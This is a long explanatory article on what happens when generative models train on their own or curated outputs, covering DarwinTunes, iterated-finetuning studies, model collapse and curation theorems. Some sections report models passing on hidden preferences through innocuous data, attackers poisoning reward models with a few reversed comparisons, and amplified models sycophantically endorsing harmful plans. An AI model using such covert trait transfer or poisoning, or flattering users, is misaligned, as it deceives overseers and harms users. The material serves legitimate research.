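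The plateau depends heavily on how much quality breeding destroys. If breeding destroyed a twentieth of it instead of a tenth, quality would level off at 95. If more complex loops were also more fragile and lost a fifth, quality would level off at 20.

### Mixing and mutation

Offspring became worse copies as the music improved. With animals, a change in surroundings could cause this, as with the daughters of aggressive hens, but the team could rule that out because a loop sounds the same on every computer. The remaining possible causes are the two things the program did to the code, mixing and mutation.

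MacCallum told New Atlas that mixing broke up good combinations. The program took bits at random from both parents, so a loop whose tune suited its bassline might have offspring with two tunes or two basslines. If each part is equally likely to come from either parent, both parts of a two-part combination come from the same parent in half the offspring, but all the parts of a five-part combination do so in only one in 16. Early loops had few good combinations to lose. Adami also thought that mixing was probably responsible.

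Mutation could have the same effect. If each part has a 2% chance of a harmful mutation, a structure of five parts survives intact 90% of the time, and one of 40 parts survives intact 45% of the time. Mutations are random, but once the music is good they usually make it worse, whereas mutated noise usually remains noise. Random mutations in the code can therefore produce a transmission bias in the music.

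Both explanations predict that transmission gets worse as loops become more complex, so the plateau alone doesn't favor either one. The evidence for mixing is somewhat better because MacCallum could describe the kind of damage it did, but that is weaker than an experiment that varied one cause and held the other fixed. Leroi told Scientific American that the team wanted to try different rates of both. Because the loops are digital, researchers could copy the population at its plateau and breed the copies under different rules.

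The team later changed how loops mixed, so that a part from one parent replaced only a similar part from the other. According to a comment in the team's voice, under a composer's essay republished from Broad Street Review (2012), the change came at about generation 3,000 and the population had since passed 7,000 generations. The published Price analysis covers only the first 2,513 generations, so it cannot show whether the new method restarted the improvement. Even a clear improvement after the change would have been weaker evidence than a comparison between copies of the population, because the mix of listeners could have changed at the same time.

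### How far the result carries

The long run used a single population, and a second long run might have levelled off at a different point. The comparison with unselected populations concerns generation 100, well before the plateau, so it supports the claim that listeners improved the music but provides little evidence about why the improvement ended.

The raters had also chosen to visit a website about evolving music. Leroi suspected that many were fans of electronic dance music, which the loops came to roughly resemble. The loops adapted to the tastes of whoever visited, and one keen visitor could rate many loops. Still, the commenter on the Broad Street Review essay is right that no one person can carry out a plan when there are many independent raters.

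Listeners could not select for how music develops over a long span, because the loops were too short. Sharon Levy, who teaches music literature at the Juilliard School, told Inside Science that much of what people value in Western music lies in how composers develop material over a much longer span.

The most serious objection concerns the rules of inheritance, which the team had to invent. In *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) point out that DarwinTunes changed its loops rarely and at random, whereas people who pass on a song or a word change it often and in consistent directions, according to what they find easy to learn or remember. They cite experiments in which people learned an artificial language from earlier learners' attempts at it. The languages acquired basic properties of real ones even though nobody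 selected among them. Songs could likewise become more musical without listeners selecting among them.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, makes the same point with the Price equation and cites the DarwinTunes paper as an example of assuming that selection explains such changes. The criticism is fair when applied to human music but weaker against the experiment itself, because the unselected populations went through the same mixing and mutation without gaining as much.

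The objection matters for AI models because training them is more like human learning than like DarwinTunes' mixing of code. Training can add to a trait as well as erode it, so AI models won't necessarily lose quality in the same way DarwinTunes did.

### Reading a plateau

Nettle's simulations show that a trait's course over generations reveals little about its causes. Each simulation follows 1,000 singers over 20 generations, and every new singer learns from five singers in the generation before. The trait is how unpredictable a song is. In the first simulation, learners prefer singers with predictable songs and copy them without bias. In the second, they choose teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with more predictable ones. In the third, they prefer singers with elaborate songs, but forgetting removes more complexity than this preference adds. Songs become simpler in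 all three, and the curves look almost identical.

In the third simulation, the curve alone would suggest that the singers liked simple songs, when they actually liked complex ones. DarwinTunes is the case in between, where selection and transmission roughly cancel and the curve is flat. A plateau therefore does not show that curators are satisfied, because they may still be selecting as strongly as they did at the start while each round of breeding or training undoes the gain.

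One way to find out is to measure the selection effect at the plateau, which will still be above zero if the curators are still selecting. Another is to pick at random for a generation and see whether the average falls. In the example above, a population averaging 45 would then produce offspring averaging 40.5. If the loops had levelled off because listeners were satisfied and breeding was faithful, the average would stay the same.

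## Language models retrained on their own outputs with nobody choosing

When developers train the next model on everything the current one writes, every output has a fitness of 1. The selection effect is then zero for every trait, and any change between generations comes from transmission. This loop is a control for loops in which people choose outputs, much like the unselected populations in DarwinTunes. Training can strengthen a trait as well as weaken it, so a chatbot might become steadily more sycophantic (readier to endorse users' beliefs, even wrong ones) without anyone rewarding it.

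### Seven planted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of growth in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters one trait at a time. The seven traits were sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and "misalignment", which here meant giving reckless financial advice.

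To plant a trait, the team trained the initial model on a small set of examples that another language model had written. This model produced new text, the next model trained on that text, and so on. Training normally restarted from the initial model in each cycle, so only the text could carry the trait forward.

The experiments used supervised finetuning, synthetic-document finetuning and preference optimization. In supervised finetuning, chat models answered requests for advice about work, health and personal dilemmas, and their successors learned to imitate the answers. In synthetic-document finetuning, models wrote free-form documents that continued neutral openings, such as news of a teenager winning a science competition. These documents were a small-scale stand-in for the AI-written web pages that later models learn from.

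GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the answers to 12 test questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. A run counted as amplification if its trait score was at least 15 points above the seeded model's in any cycle from the fourth onward. The team chose 15 points to stay above the scoring noise.

In the first two regimes, traits mostly held steady or faded. Only 12 of the 270 synthetic-document runs amplified a trait. Large samples preserved traits best. With 250 or 1,000 outputs per cycle, bliss stayed roughly level, and in some runs it lasted for 20 cycles without growing. Small changes in setup could stop growth. Bliss and misalignment rose in some document runs with 30 outputs per cycle, but not with 50. In supervised finetuning, superstition climbed when the team had planted it with 24 examples, but fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle when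 they had used 26.

Chance probably explains part of this. If half of a model's outputs show a trait, the share in a random sample of 30 typically differs from half by 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 in a sample of 1,000. The next model then learns from whatever share its sample contains. The 15-point rule also uses a run's highest later score, which favours runs that scored high by chance.

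Certain seeded models had a real tendency to grow more extreme, so chance in sampling can't fully explain the amplification. When the team reran some of the supervised cases from the same seeded models with new random sampling and training, 43 of 170 reruns amplified, including 20 of 30 for hopelessness under the standard restarts. When the team also remade the seeded model, only 1 of 170 did. These seeded models were hard to reproduce. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples moved the seeded model from the team's 5% mark to its 40% mark, so a remade model often started with almost none of the trait.

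When a trait did grow, the writing usually got worse. One superstitious model reached nearly the maximum score for luckiness by producing mostly strings of lucky emojis, and hopeless models kept repeating the same apology. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural defence, since a chatbot that writes nonsense is of little use. The defence is weakest for sycophancy, because the amplified sycophantic models stayed fluent even as they fell into stock phrases of praise. They also kept endorsing plans such as replacing surgery with essential oils.

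### Always preferring the newest model

The preference-optimization runs are a different kind of experiment because they include selection. In each pair, the favoured reply came from the newest model and the rejected one from the initial model. No one read the replies, but always favouring the newest model's replies also favours whatever traits are more common in them.

The selection effect on a trait gets stronger as the trait grows. Suppose the newest model gives superstitious advice in 30% of its replies and the initial model in 10%. The rate is 20% across all the paired replies and 30% across the favoured ones, so the selection effect is +10 points. If the newest model reaches 60%, the rate across all the pairs is 35% and the selection effect is +25 points.

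This kind of selection doesn't guarantee that the trait will keep rising. The favoured replies are an ordinary sample of the newest model's writing, so a model that only matched them would stay at 30%. To go higher, training has to push the trait above its rate in the favoured replies, as preference optimization can. The result then depends on which model each round starts from. If each round adds 6 points and developers carry over the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), successive models reach 36%, 42% and 48%. If they restart from the initial model every time, each round ends at 16%.

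Roe and colleagues found much the same pattern. When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, superstition and bliss rose under a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment hardly at all. The increases also occurred when the rejected replies came from the model two cycles back instead of the initial model. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, traits mostly did not rise, and in the one configuration where they did, they stopped rising after the second cycle.

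The team also trained a single model repeatedly on its own documents, carrying over the weights each time instead of restarting, but without preference pairs, and found no significant growth. Growth was reliable only when training combined the preference with carried-over weights.

The preference runs also lost less coherence. Scores often stayed high, although the sentences became very short by the fourth cycle. Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying regime because a model can become more biased while still appearing to work. They suggest limiting how many rounds build on one another. The regime resembles the way a company might keep updating one chatbot on its users' feedback. Most of these runs used at most 160 pairs per cycle and models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The rule that users always prefer the newest model was also an assumption.

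### Why copies drift back

The fading of planted traits has a precedent in research on how languages evolve. In iterated learning, each learner learns a language from examples the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out what such a chain converges to.

Their learners have a prior, which is the probability they give each language before hearing any examples. After hearing some, they update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. They then choose a language at random according to the updated probabilities, so a language with a 70% probability gets chosen 70% of the time.

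Write P(h) for the prior probability of language h, P(d|h) for the chance that a speaker of h produces examples d, and P(h|d) for the learner's updated probability. If the current speaker's language follows the prior, the next learner chooses h with probability

Σ_d P(h|d) Σ_h′ P(d|h′)P(h′) = Σ_d P(h|d)P(d) = P(h)

Therefore, if one generation's languages follow the prior, the next generation's will too. The chain also converges to the prior from any starting language, as long as learners can get from any language to any other. The first speaker's language matters less with each generation, while the prior influences every generation equally.

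A small example from the paper shows how fast this can happen. Two languages, A and B, each have one word, which speakers use for some objects but not others. The languages agree on half of the objects that come up. Speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and the prior gives A a probability of 60%. Each learner sees one object and hears whether the speaker uses the word for it.

When the languages agree about the object, the learner finds out nothing and chooses A with probability 60%. When they disagree and the speaker's response fits A, the probability of A rises to (0.6 × 0.95)/(0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05), or 97%. A response that fits B lowers it to 7%. Putting these cases together, a learner with an A-speaking teacher ends up with B 24% of the time, and a learner with a B-speaking teacher ends up with A 36% of the time. The chance that a learner speaks A then changes as follows:

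| Learner | First speaker uses A | First speaker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 76% | 36% |
| 2nd | 66% | 50% |
| 3rd | 63% | 56% |
| 4th | 61% | 58% |

When A's share is 60%, switches from A to B balance switches from B to A, since 24% of 60 equals 36% of 40. Nobody prefers either language, so all of the change comes from transmission. Transmission raises A's share when it is below 60% and lowers it when it is above. A transmission bias can therefore move a trait toward a particular level, and the direction of change depends on whether the trait starts above or below that level.

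In Roe and colleagues' first two regimes, every cycle restarted from the same initial model, which works roughly like a prior in which the planted trait is rare. The theory predicts that the trait will fade, and that larger samples will slow the fading because they give each learner more evidence. The team found both effects. Roe and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that iterated training instead amplifies biases already present in the initial model.

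Whether learners converge on the prior depends on how they choose a language. If they always choose the most likely one, A ends up at 95% in the example for any prior between 50% and 95%, so a slight bias has the same effect as a strong one. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual method of training neural networks can be interpreted as this kind of choice. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which a slight bias grew. They ran 300 generations of ten small neural networks that learned the meanings of words for quantities. The networks started from random beginnings and arrived at meanings like "at least three", which stay true as the number rises, rather than meanings like "an even number".

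The number of teachers also matters. In Smith's *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (2009), each learner heard three utterances, possibly from different speakers, but still chose a single language. When the learners' prior gave one language a probability of 60%, that language spread from half the population to 98%. If it began with less than about 45% of the speakers, the other language took over. Learners who hear a mixture tend to choose the majority language at a rate higher than its share of speakers, so the majority grows.

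Some chains never drift from their starting language. If the two languages differed on every object and speakers made no mistakes, each learner would copy the teacher perfectly and the first language would last forever. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) also describes how developers can keep a chain close to its starting language by making the training sessions slightly longer each generation.

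Language models only loosely meet the theorem's assumptions. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) points out that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. The theory gives good reason to expect a pull towards the initial model's tendencies, but we can't use it to predict how strong the pull will be or whether training will exaggerate those tendencies.

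### The loss of rare variants

Even a model that exactly copied the frequencies in its training data would lose variety. Suppose a phrase appears in one output in 1,000 and the next model trains on 1,000 outputs. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, in which case no later model would write it. When the phrase survives, it is on average more common than before, so its expected frequency stays the same. But over many generations, more and more rare phrases disappear.

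Shumailov and colleagues reported this kind of loss in generative models in *Nature* in 2024. Researchers call it model collapse, although they also use the term for a more general decline in quality. This loss matters for later selection because curators can't pick a variant that the model no longer produces.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that the outcome depends on whether developers keep the old data. If each generation's outputs replace the previous training set, errors build up. The paper concludes that developers avoid collapse, rather than just delaying it, if they keep the original human data and add each generation's outputs to it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, argues that mixing human and synthetic data generally leaves some damage unless the share of synthetic data shrinks towards zero.

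The two sides were partly measuring different things. *Position* (2025) explains that accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, even though the share of human data falls towards zero. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of purely real data. A model's error can stay bounded over many generations and still be higher than that of the model trained on real data.

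By 2026 the debate was mostly about which conditions prevent collapse and how much human data is needed. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that prevention takes more human data than earlier work implied. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites some settings where a little synthetic data did serious harm and others where mixing human and synthetic data avoided collapse completely. Keeping human data clearly helps, but no single proportion is safe in every setting. These results mostly leave out curators, whose choices change what the human data have to counteract.

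Some properties of a model's outputs improve for a few generations before they decline. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, retrained two language models for ten generations on all of their outputs, on a random 70%, or on the 70% that a larger model rated best at conveying information. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this consistency rose until the third generation, to 0.47 on their scale, and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Only the quality filter sustained it. Large effects confirmed all five of the paper's predictions, which is unusually tidy, so the results need independent replication. If they hold up, improvement over the first few generations is a poor guide to how a model will perform by the tenth.

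### Traits that the training text does not show

In the cases so far, the trait was visible in the outputs, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pass on a trait through text that shows no sign of it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard replies containing anything other than properly formatted numbers, train a "student" model on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student may then answer "cats" much more often than it did before this training.

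In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the student picked up the teacher's traits only when the two started from the same model, or from models that behaved alike. They also proved a result that helps to explain why. If the teacher and student start with the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't make the student worse at the objective the teacher was trained on. The change that made the teacher favour cats also slightly altered the numbers it chose, and training the student on those numbers can partly reproduce the change in the student.

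Every number list scores zero for the trait "mentions cats", so the selection effect on that trait is zero whichever lists a curator picks. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that people can't see the patterns by inspecting the data, although comparing the student's internal activity before and after training can reveal the preference. A curator who reads only the outputs therefore can't recognize the hidden trait and select against it.

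Ordinary prose can carry such traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), animal preferences passed through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text despite heavy filtering. Two of the five preferences transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one setting, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its replies when the prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% when the prompt was empty, compared with 9% before this training. If these results carry over to larger models, the effect is less of a concern for developers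 who train all the weights.

A hidden trait can last for many generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to favour owls and then ran three chains of ten generations. Each new model was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor. The first model in each chain named owls in every test answer. The share of answers naming owls fell to 55.6% after one generation of training on numbers and to 21.1% after ten. The original model never named an owl in 300 answers.

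A pull towards the original model would produce this slow decline, but ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would eventually vanish. The percentages may also not be typical, since Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because most of the first model's outputs passed the numbers-only filter.

Without the system prompt, the tenth-generation students never named owls, but their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-preferring models on every test question. Adding a student's shift to the original model made it name owls in 19% of its answers, even without the system prompt. A developer who tested the students only without the system prompt would have wrongly concluded that the preference was gone.

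Automatic curators can reintroduce selection without anyone noticing. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), later studies found that the choice of training data can also transmit hidden traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden preference scored a student's outputs, and the student picked up the preference from the scores alone. To a first approximation, the transfer depends on the covariance between the judge's scores and how much each output's probability would change if the student moved towards the preference. The judge in effect selects for the trait even though the outputs never mention it. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model from the student, which gives developers a reason to take automatic curators from another model family.

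## A proof that training on picked images maximizes the pickers' reward

When developers train on every output, all change comes from transmission. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed the opposite case, in which people choose among the outputs and training copies the chosen ones perfectly. They proved that the average reward, a score for how much the pickers like an output, rises towards the highest level the first model could reach.

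The model is based on image generators such as Midjourney. A user types a description, gets four pictures and can ask for an enlarged version of one of them. JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney images, contains only pictures that users enlarged. A generator trained on JourneyDB therefore learns from the users' choices, although the dataset includes no ratings or rejected pictures. A reward model trained on people's ratings of AI-made images selected the pictures in another dataset, LAION-Aesthetics. According to the documentation for those ratings, the raters were not a diverse group and came mostly from rich Western countries.

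### Choosing and refitting

In each round, the current model generates K pictures independently and a person picks one. If r(x) is the reward of picture x, the chance of picking it is

e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over all K pictures)

If one of four pictures has an e^r of 3 and the other three each have an e^r of 1, the person picks the first picture 3/6, or half, of the time. With two pictures, this choice rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models on people's comparisons.

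With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any mixture of pictures, the next model's best fit is the exact distribution of the picked pictures. Any trait that can be scored on a picture therefore has the same average in the next model's outputs as among the picked pictures. In the Price equation, this makes the transmission term zero and leaves only the covariance term.

If p(x) is the current model's probability of producing picture x, the next model's probability is

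p_next(x) = p(x)H(x)

where H(x) is the average, over the K − 1 pictures that x happens to compete with, of

K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the competitors)

H(x), the picture's fitness, can't exceed K, the number of candidates, because at best a picture is picked every time it appears. With four candidates, a picture can become at most four times as common in one round.

When K is large, chance differences between groups of competitors average out, and the update becomes

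**p_next(x) = p(x)e^r(x) / E[e^r]**

### A worked example and Fisher's theorem

Suppose a model makes two types of picture, plain ones with an e^r of 1 and striking ones with an e^r of 3. At the start, 10% are striking. The average e^r is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so the next share of striking pictures is 0.1 × 3/1.2 = 25%. Further rounds give:

| Round | Striking pictures | Mean of e^r | Variance of e^r | Variance ÷ mean |
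|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 90% | 2.8 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

The last column is exactly the amount by which the mean rises in the next round. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. It follows from the Price equation if the trait is fitness itself. The covariance of w with w is its variance, so with perfect transmission

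Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

*Fitness and Overfitness* (2025) derives this form for populations with separate generations and fixed fitnesses. In the picture loop, e^r takes the place of the fitness w. The average r also rises, because a higher r always gives a picture a better chance of being picked.

Ferbach and colleagues' Lemma 2.2 gives a guarantee for any number of candidates. If r* is the highest reward, the mean of e^r rises each round by at least

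((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r)/e^r*

This bound is weaker than Fisher's formula because it divides by the maximum of e^r instead of the mean. In the example's first round, it guarantees a rise of 0.12 when K is large, while the actual rise is 0.30. With four candidates, as in Midjourney, it guarantees 0.09 and the actual rise is 0.17. The share of striking pictures then rises from 10% to 19%, 32%, 51% and 70% in successive rounds, so choosing from fewer candidates slows the loop but doesn't change where it ends.

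### Where the loop ends

The mean of e^r cannot exceed the maximum of e^r, so its rises over all rounds have a finite total. Each rise is at least a fixed fraction of that round's variance, so the variances also have a finite total and must shrink to zero. With zero variance, all the pictures are equally good and the pickers have no basis for choosing between them. In DarwinTunes, by contrast, listeners were still selecting when the music stopped improving.

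The limit depends on the first model because the update only multiplies each picture's existing probability, so a picture with a probability of zero stays at zero. Pictures that tie for the highest reward all get the same multiplier, so they keep their original proportions to one another. The loop therefore converges to the first model's distribution, restricted to its highest-reward pictures.

The update also connects the loop to reinforcement learning. After t rounds, p₀(x) has been multiplied by e^r(x) t times, so

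p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x)e^(t·r(x))

Reward training with a drift penalty of strength β maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of distance from the starting model (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL). Its solution is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x)e^(r(x)/β)

Retraining on picked images for t rounds produces the same model as reward training with a penalty of β = 1/t. In the example, four rounds multiply the odds of a striking picture by 3⁴ = 81, from 1:9 to 9:1, and a single run of reward training with a penalty of 1/4 would produce the same model. A developer who does reward training chooses the penalty once, but in a retraining loop the equivalent penalty weakens with each round, even though nobody has decided to let the model drift further.

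### Airplanes and confident classifications

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images, a simulated picker kept 2,500, and the model retrained on those. An image classifier with 92% accuracy supplied the rewards.

In one experiment, the reward was five times a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane. An image with a probability of 1 was therefore e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to be picked as an image with a probability of 0. Within ten rounds, almost all the generated images showed airplanes, as the theorem predicts.

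In another, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. The reward did not depend on which class that was, but the class proportions became more and more unequal. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so selecting for confidence also selected for those classes. Breeders get correlated responses like this one. Here we know that class was not itself part of the reward, because the researchers wrote the reward. Three repeated runs gave similar results.

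Precision, a measure of how many generated images look like real ones, rose, so the images did not get worse individually. But the set as a whole moved far from the real photographs, which someone checking images one at a time could miss. Ferbach and colleagues attribute this shift mostly to the unequal class proportions.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, found a similar side effect in text. Le retrained a small pretrained language model for ten generations on the half of its outputs to which it assigned the highest likelihood. Such typical text has few rare words, so the training text ended up with only 5% as many of them as at the start, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. In a simpler model, selecting for rare words preserved more of them but made predictions of human text worse, because the filter also kept the errors around those words.

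The collapse to airplanes probably exaggerates the effect on a service like Midjourney. The CIFAR-10 model had no prompts, so an airplane image could be picked over a frog image. A Midjourney user who asks for a frog gets four pictures meant to show frogs. If the model were refit exactly for each prompt, users' requests would determine the mix of subjects, and picking would narrow the variety of frog pictures.

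### Adding real data

Ferbach and colleagues repeated the confidence experiment with two real images for every picked one. The classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward rose for a while before levelling off. The loop settles when dilution by the real images cancels the effect of the pickers' selection.

The two-type example shows how much difference the proportion makes. Suppose the reference data always contain 10% striking pictures, and K is large:

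| Reference data in training | Striking pictures in the long run | Mean of e^r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.00 |
| 10% | 87% | 2.73 |
| 50% | 37% | 1.74 |
| Two-thirds | 22% | 1.44 |

When two-thirds of the training mixture is reference data, the pickers raise the share from 22% to 46% in every round, and training on the mixture lowers it back to 22%. The share stays far below the best the model could reach, even though the pickers are still selecting strongly.

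The paper proves two bounds for mixed training that starts from the reference distribution. Let λ be the amount of picked data per unit of reference data. The mean of e^r always stays above its reference level by at least

(λ/(1 + λ)³) × ((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r)/e^r*

where the variance is the one in the reference data. The other bound limits how far the model drifts. If λ is less than 1/(K − 1), the KL distance from the reference distribution never exceeds

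−log(1 − λ(K − 1))

Together the two bounds guarantee some improvement and limited drift, which is also the aim of reward training with a penalty, but they are not very informative in practice. With two-thirds reference data, the improvement bound guarantees a mean e^r of only 1.22 in the example, while the true limit is 1.44. The drift bound applies only if the picked share of the training data is below 1/K, or a quarter when users choose among four pictures.

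Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that under the same condition, the loop also converges to a single distribution from any starting point. They left open whether it always converges with less reference data. They found that any amount of reference data is enough when the number of candidates is unlimited and the data include some pictures with the highest reward.

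They also showed that reference data make the outcome less sensitive to small errors in the reward. Suppose two equally common pictures have e^r values of 3.00 and 3.03. Without reference data, the second eventually replaces the first, even if the difference is a measurement error. If half the training data are reference data in which the two are equally common, the second settles at about 50.3%.

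### Exact learning and new variants

Le's experiments test the assumption that models copy their training data exactly. A simple language model that only counts sequences of up to three words lost rare words as fast as random sampling predicts, to within 3 percentage points. The pretrained model lost them more slowly. After ten generations without filtering, its training text kept 59% of the rare words, although sampling alone predicted 33%. Each generation started again from the same pretrained weights, which probably supplied words that sampling had dropped. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes trained networks in general as random sampling plus a measurable bias.

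Transmission is therefore not zero in real models, and it can change the outcome. If training makes good pictures worse, reward can level off early, as it did in DarwinTunes. If training generalizes from the picked pictures, a new model may make pictures the old one never would have, and reward can exceed the theorem's limit.

The theorem's limit may also be too high, because it includes pictures that the first model would almost never make. Suppose one in a million of the first model's pictures is striking. According to the formula, striking pictures make up half of the output after 13 rounds. But a sample of 50,000 pictures has a 95% chance of containing none, and a model refitted exactly to such a sample would never make one again.

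Other models can introduce new variants. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, found that models trained on one another's outputs can learn concepts they lacked, but that their performance on shared tasks also becomes more similar.

### Malicious pickers

The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same reward and that it never changes. In practice, exposure to a model's outputs can shift people's tastes, as Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. Even if tastes stay fixed, pickers may want different things from one another.

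Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, considered a company that sends people to a rival's service to pick bad pictures. If they make a fraction φ of the picks and their reward is s, the update for large K becomes

p_next(x) = p(x)[(1 − φ)e^r(x)/E[e^r] + φe^s(x)/E[e^s]]

The ordinary users' mean e^r then changes by

(1 − φ)Var(e^r)/E[e^r] + φCov(e^r, e^s)/E[e^s]

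Wei and Zhang proved upper and lower bounds of this form for any number of candidates. If the covariance is positive, the malicious pickers still favour some of what users like, and the users' reward keeps rising. If it is negative, the users' reward is not guaranteed to keep rising.

A negative covariance doesn't always do lasting harm, however. Suppose malicious pickers in the two-type example give plain pictures a weight of 3 and striking ones a weight of 1. The covariance is negative whenever both types of picture are present. But if malicious pickers make less than a quarter of the picks, striking pictures still take over completely. If their share of the picks, φ, is between a quarter and three-quarters, the share of striking pictures settles at (3 − 4φ)/2, which is 70% when φ is 0.4. If φ is above three-quarters, striking pictures disappear.

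Wei and Zhang's experiments show that less manipulation can be enough when a reward model does the picking. They ranked the CIFAR-10 classes in a fixed order of preference, with airplanes first, and trained a reward model on comparisons between images. In each round, the reward model selected 25,000 of 50,000 generated images. With honest comparisons, airplanes became steadily more common. When an attacker reversed the 20% of comparisons chosen to do the most damage, the generator ended up making mostly images from the least-liked classes. Reversing a random 20% did much less harm, although results varied between runs. A reward model generalizes from its training comparisons, so a few well-chosen reversals can change its scores for images that nobody compared.

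Image quality did not fall noticeably, so a quality check would probably have missed the attack. Adding real data brought the class proportions closer to those in the real photographs but didn't restore the users' order of preference. Reference data move a model towards the reference mixture, whether the pickers moving it away are malicious or honest.

### Pickers who disagree

The same formula describes two sincere groups with opposite tastes. If half of the pickers weight striking pictures three to one over other pictures and the other half do the reverse, the loop settles at equal shares of the two kinds from any starting mix. When striking pictures are rare, the group that prefers them picks them at a rate far above their share of the output, and the other group has few of them to reject. Disagreement can therefore preserve variety without any reference data, but only if people choose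 among at least three pictures. If they choose between two, equal groups leave the shares where they began, and if one group is larger, the kind it prefers takes over the output entirely.

Zhao and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they modelled disagreement by adding random variation to each candidate's reward separately, as if a different person had scored each picture. For large K, the loop then maximizes the average of e^r over people rather than the average of r. Suppose everyone gives a safe picture a weight (e^r) of 2, while half of people give a divisive one a weight of 5 and the other half 0.2. The divisive picture has a higher average weight (2.6), so it takes over, although its average r is lower (0, against 0.69 for the safe one).

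If each person instead judges all the candidates by one consistent taste, the same numbers lead to a mixture of 22% divisive and 78% safe pictures. This version seems more realistic for lasting differences in taste, because Midjourney users compare all four pictures themselves. Zhao and colleagues' version fits passing moods and careless clicks better.

*The Alignment Game* by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) models two curators who act one after the other and may disagree. A model's owner selects training data, and the public then decides which of the new model's outputs to share. If the two have the same favourites, variety disappears quickly. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If they have no favourites in common, Falahati and colleagues find that the owner's survive and the public only chooses among them.

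The owner's advantage depends on how the two choices combine. If every round trains only on outputs that have passed both choices, and K is large, the owner's and the public's weights multiply. Their order then makes no difference, and the loop maximizes the sum of the two rewards. A compromise picture that both weight at 2.5 scores 6.25, so it beats each side's favourites, which score 4 because one side weights them at 4 and the other at 1.

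Falahati and colleagues also present a theorem that a loop of this kind can't simultaneously keep both sides' separate favourites, give both sides equal influence, and reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting model. The two groups with opposite tastes in the two-type example achieve all three, so the impossibility doesn't extend to curators who pick separately and pool their choices.

### Models that train on each other's outputs

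Web data contains the outputs of many models, so one model's pickers can influence another model. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), Zhang, Wei and Zhang proved that two models exchanging data still settle at a single stable point if both train on enough real data. But more human picking can make a model worse by its own users' standards.

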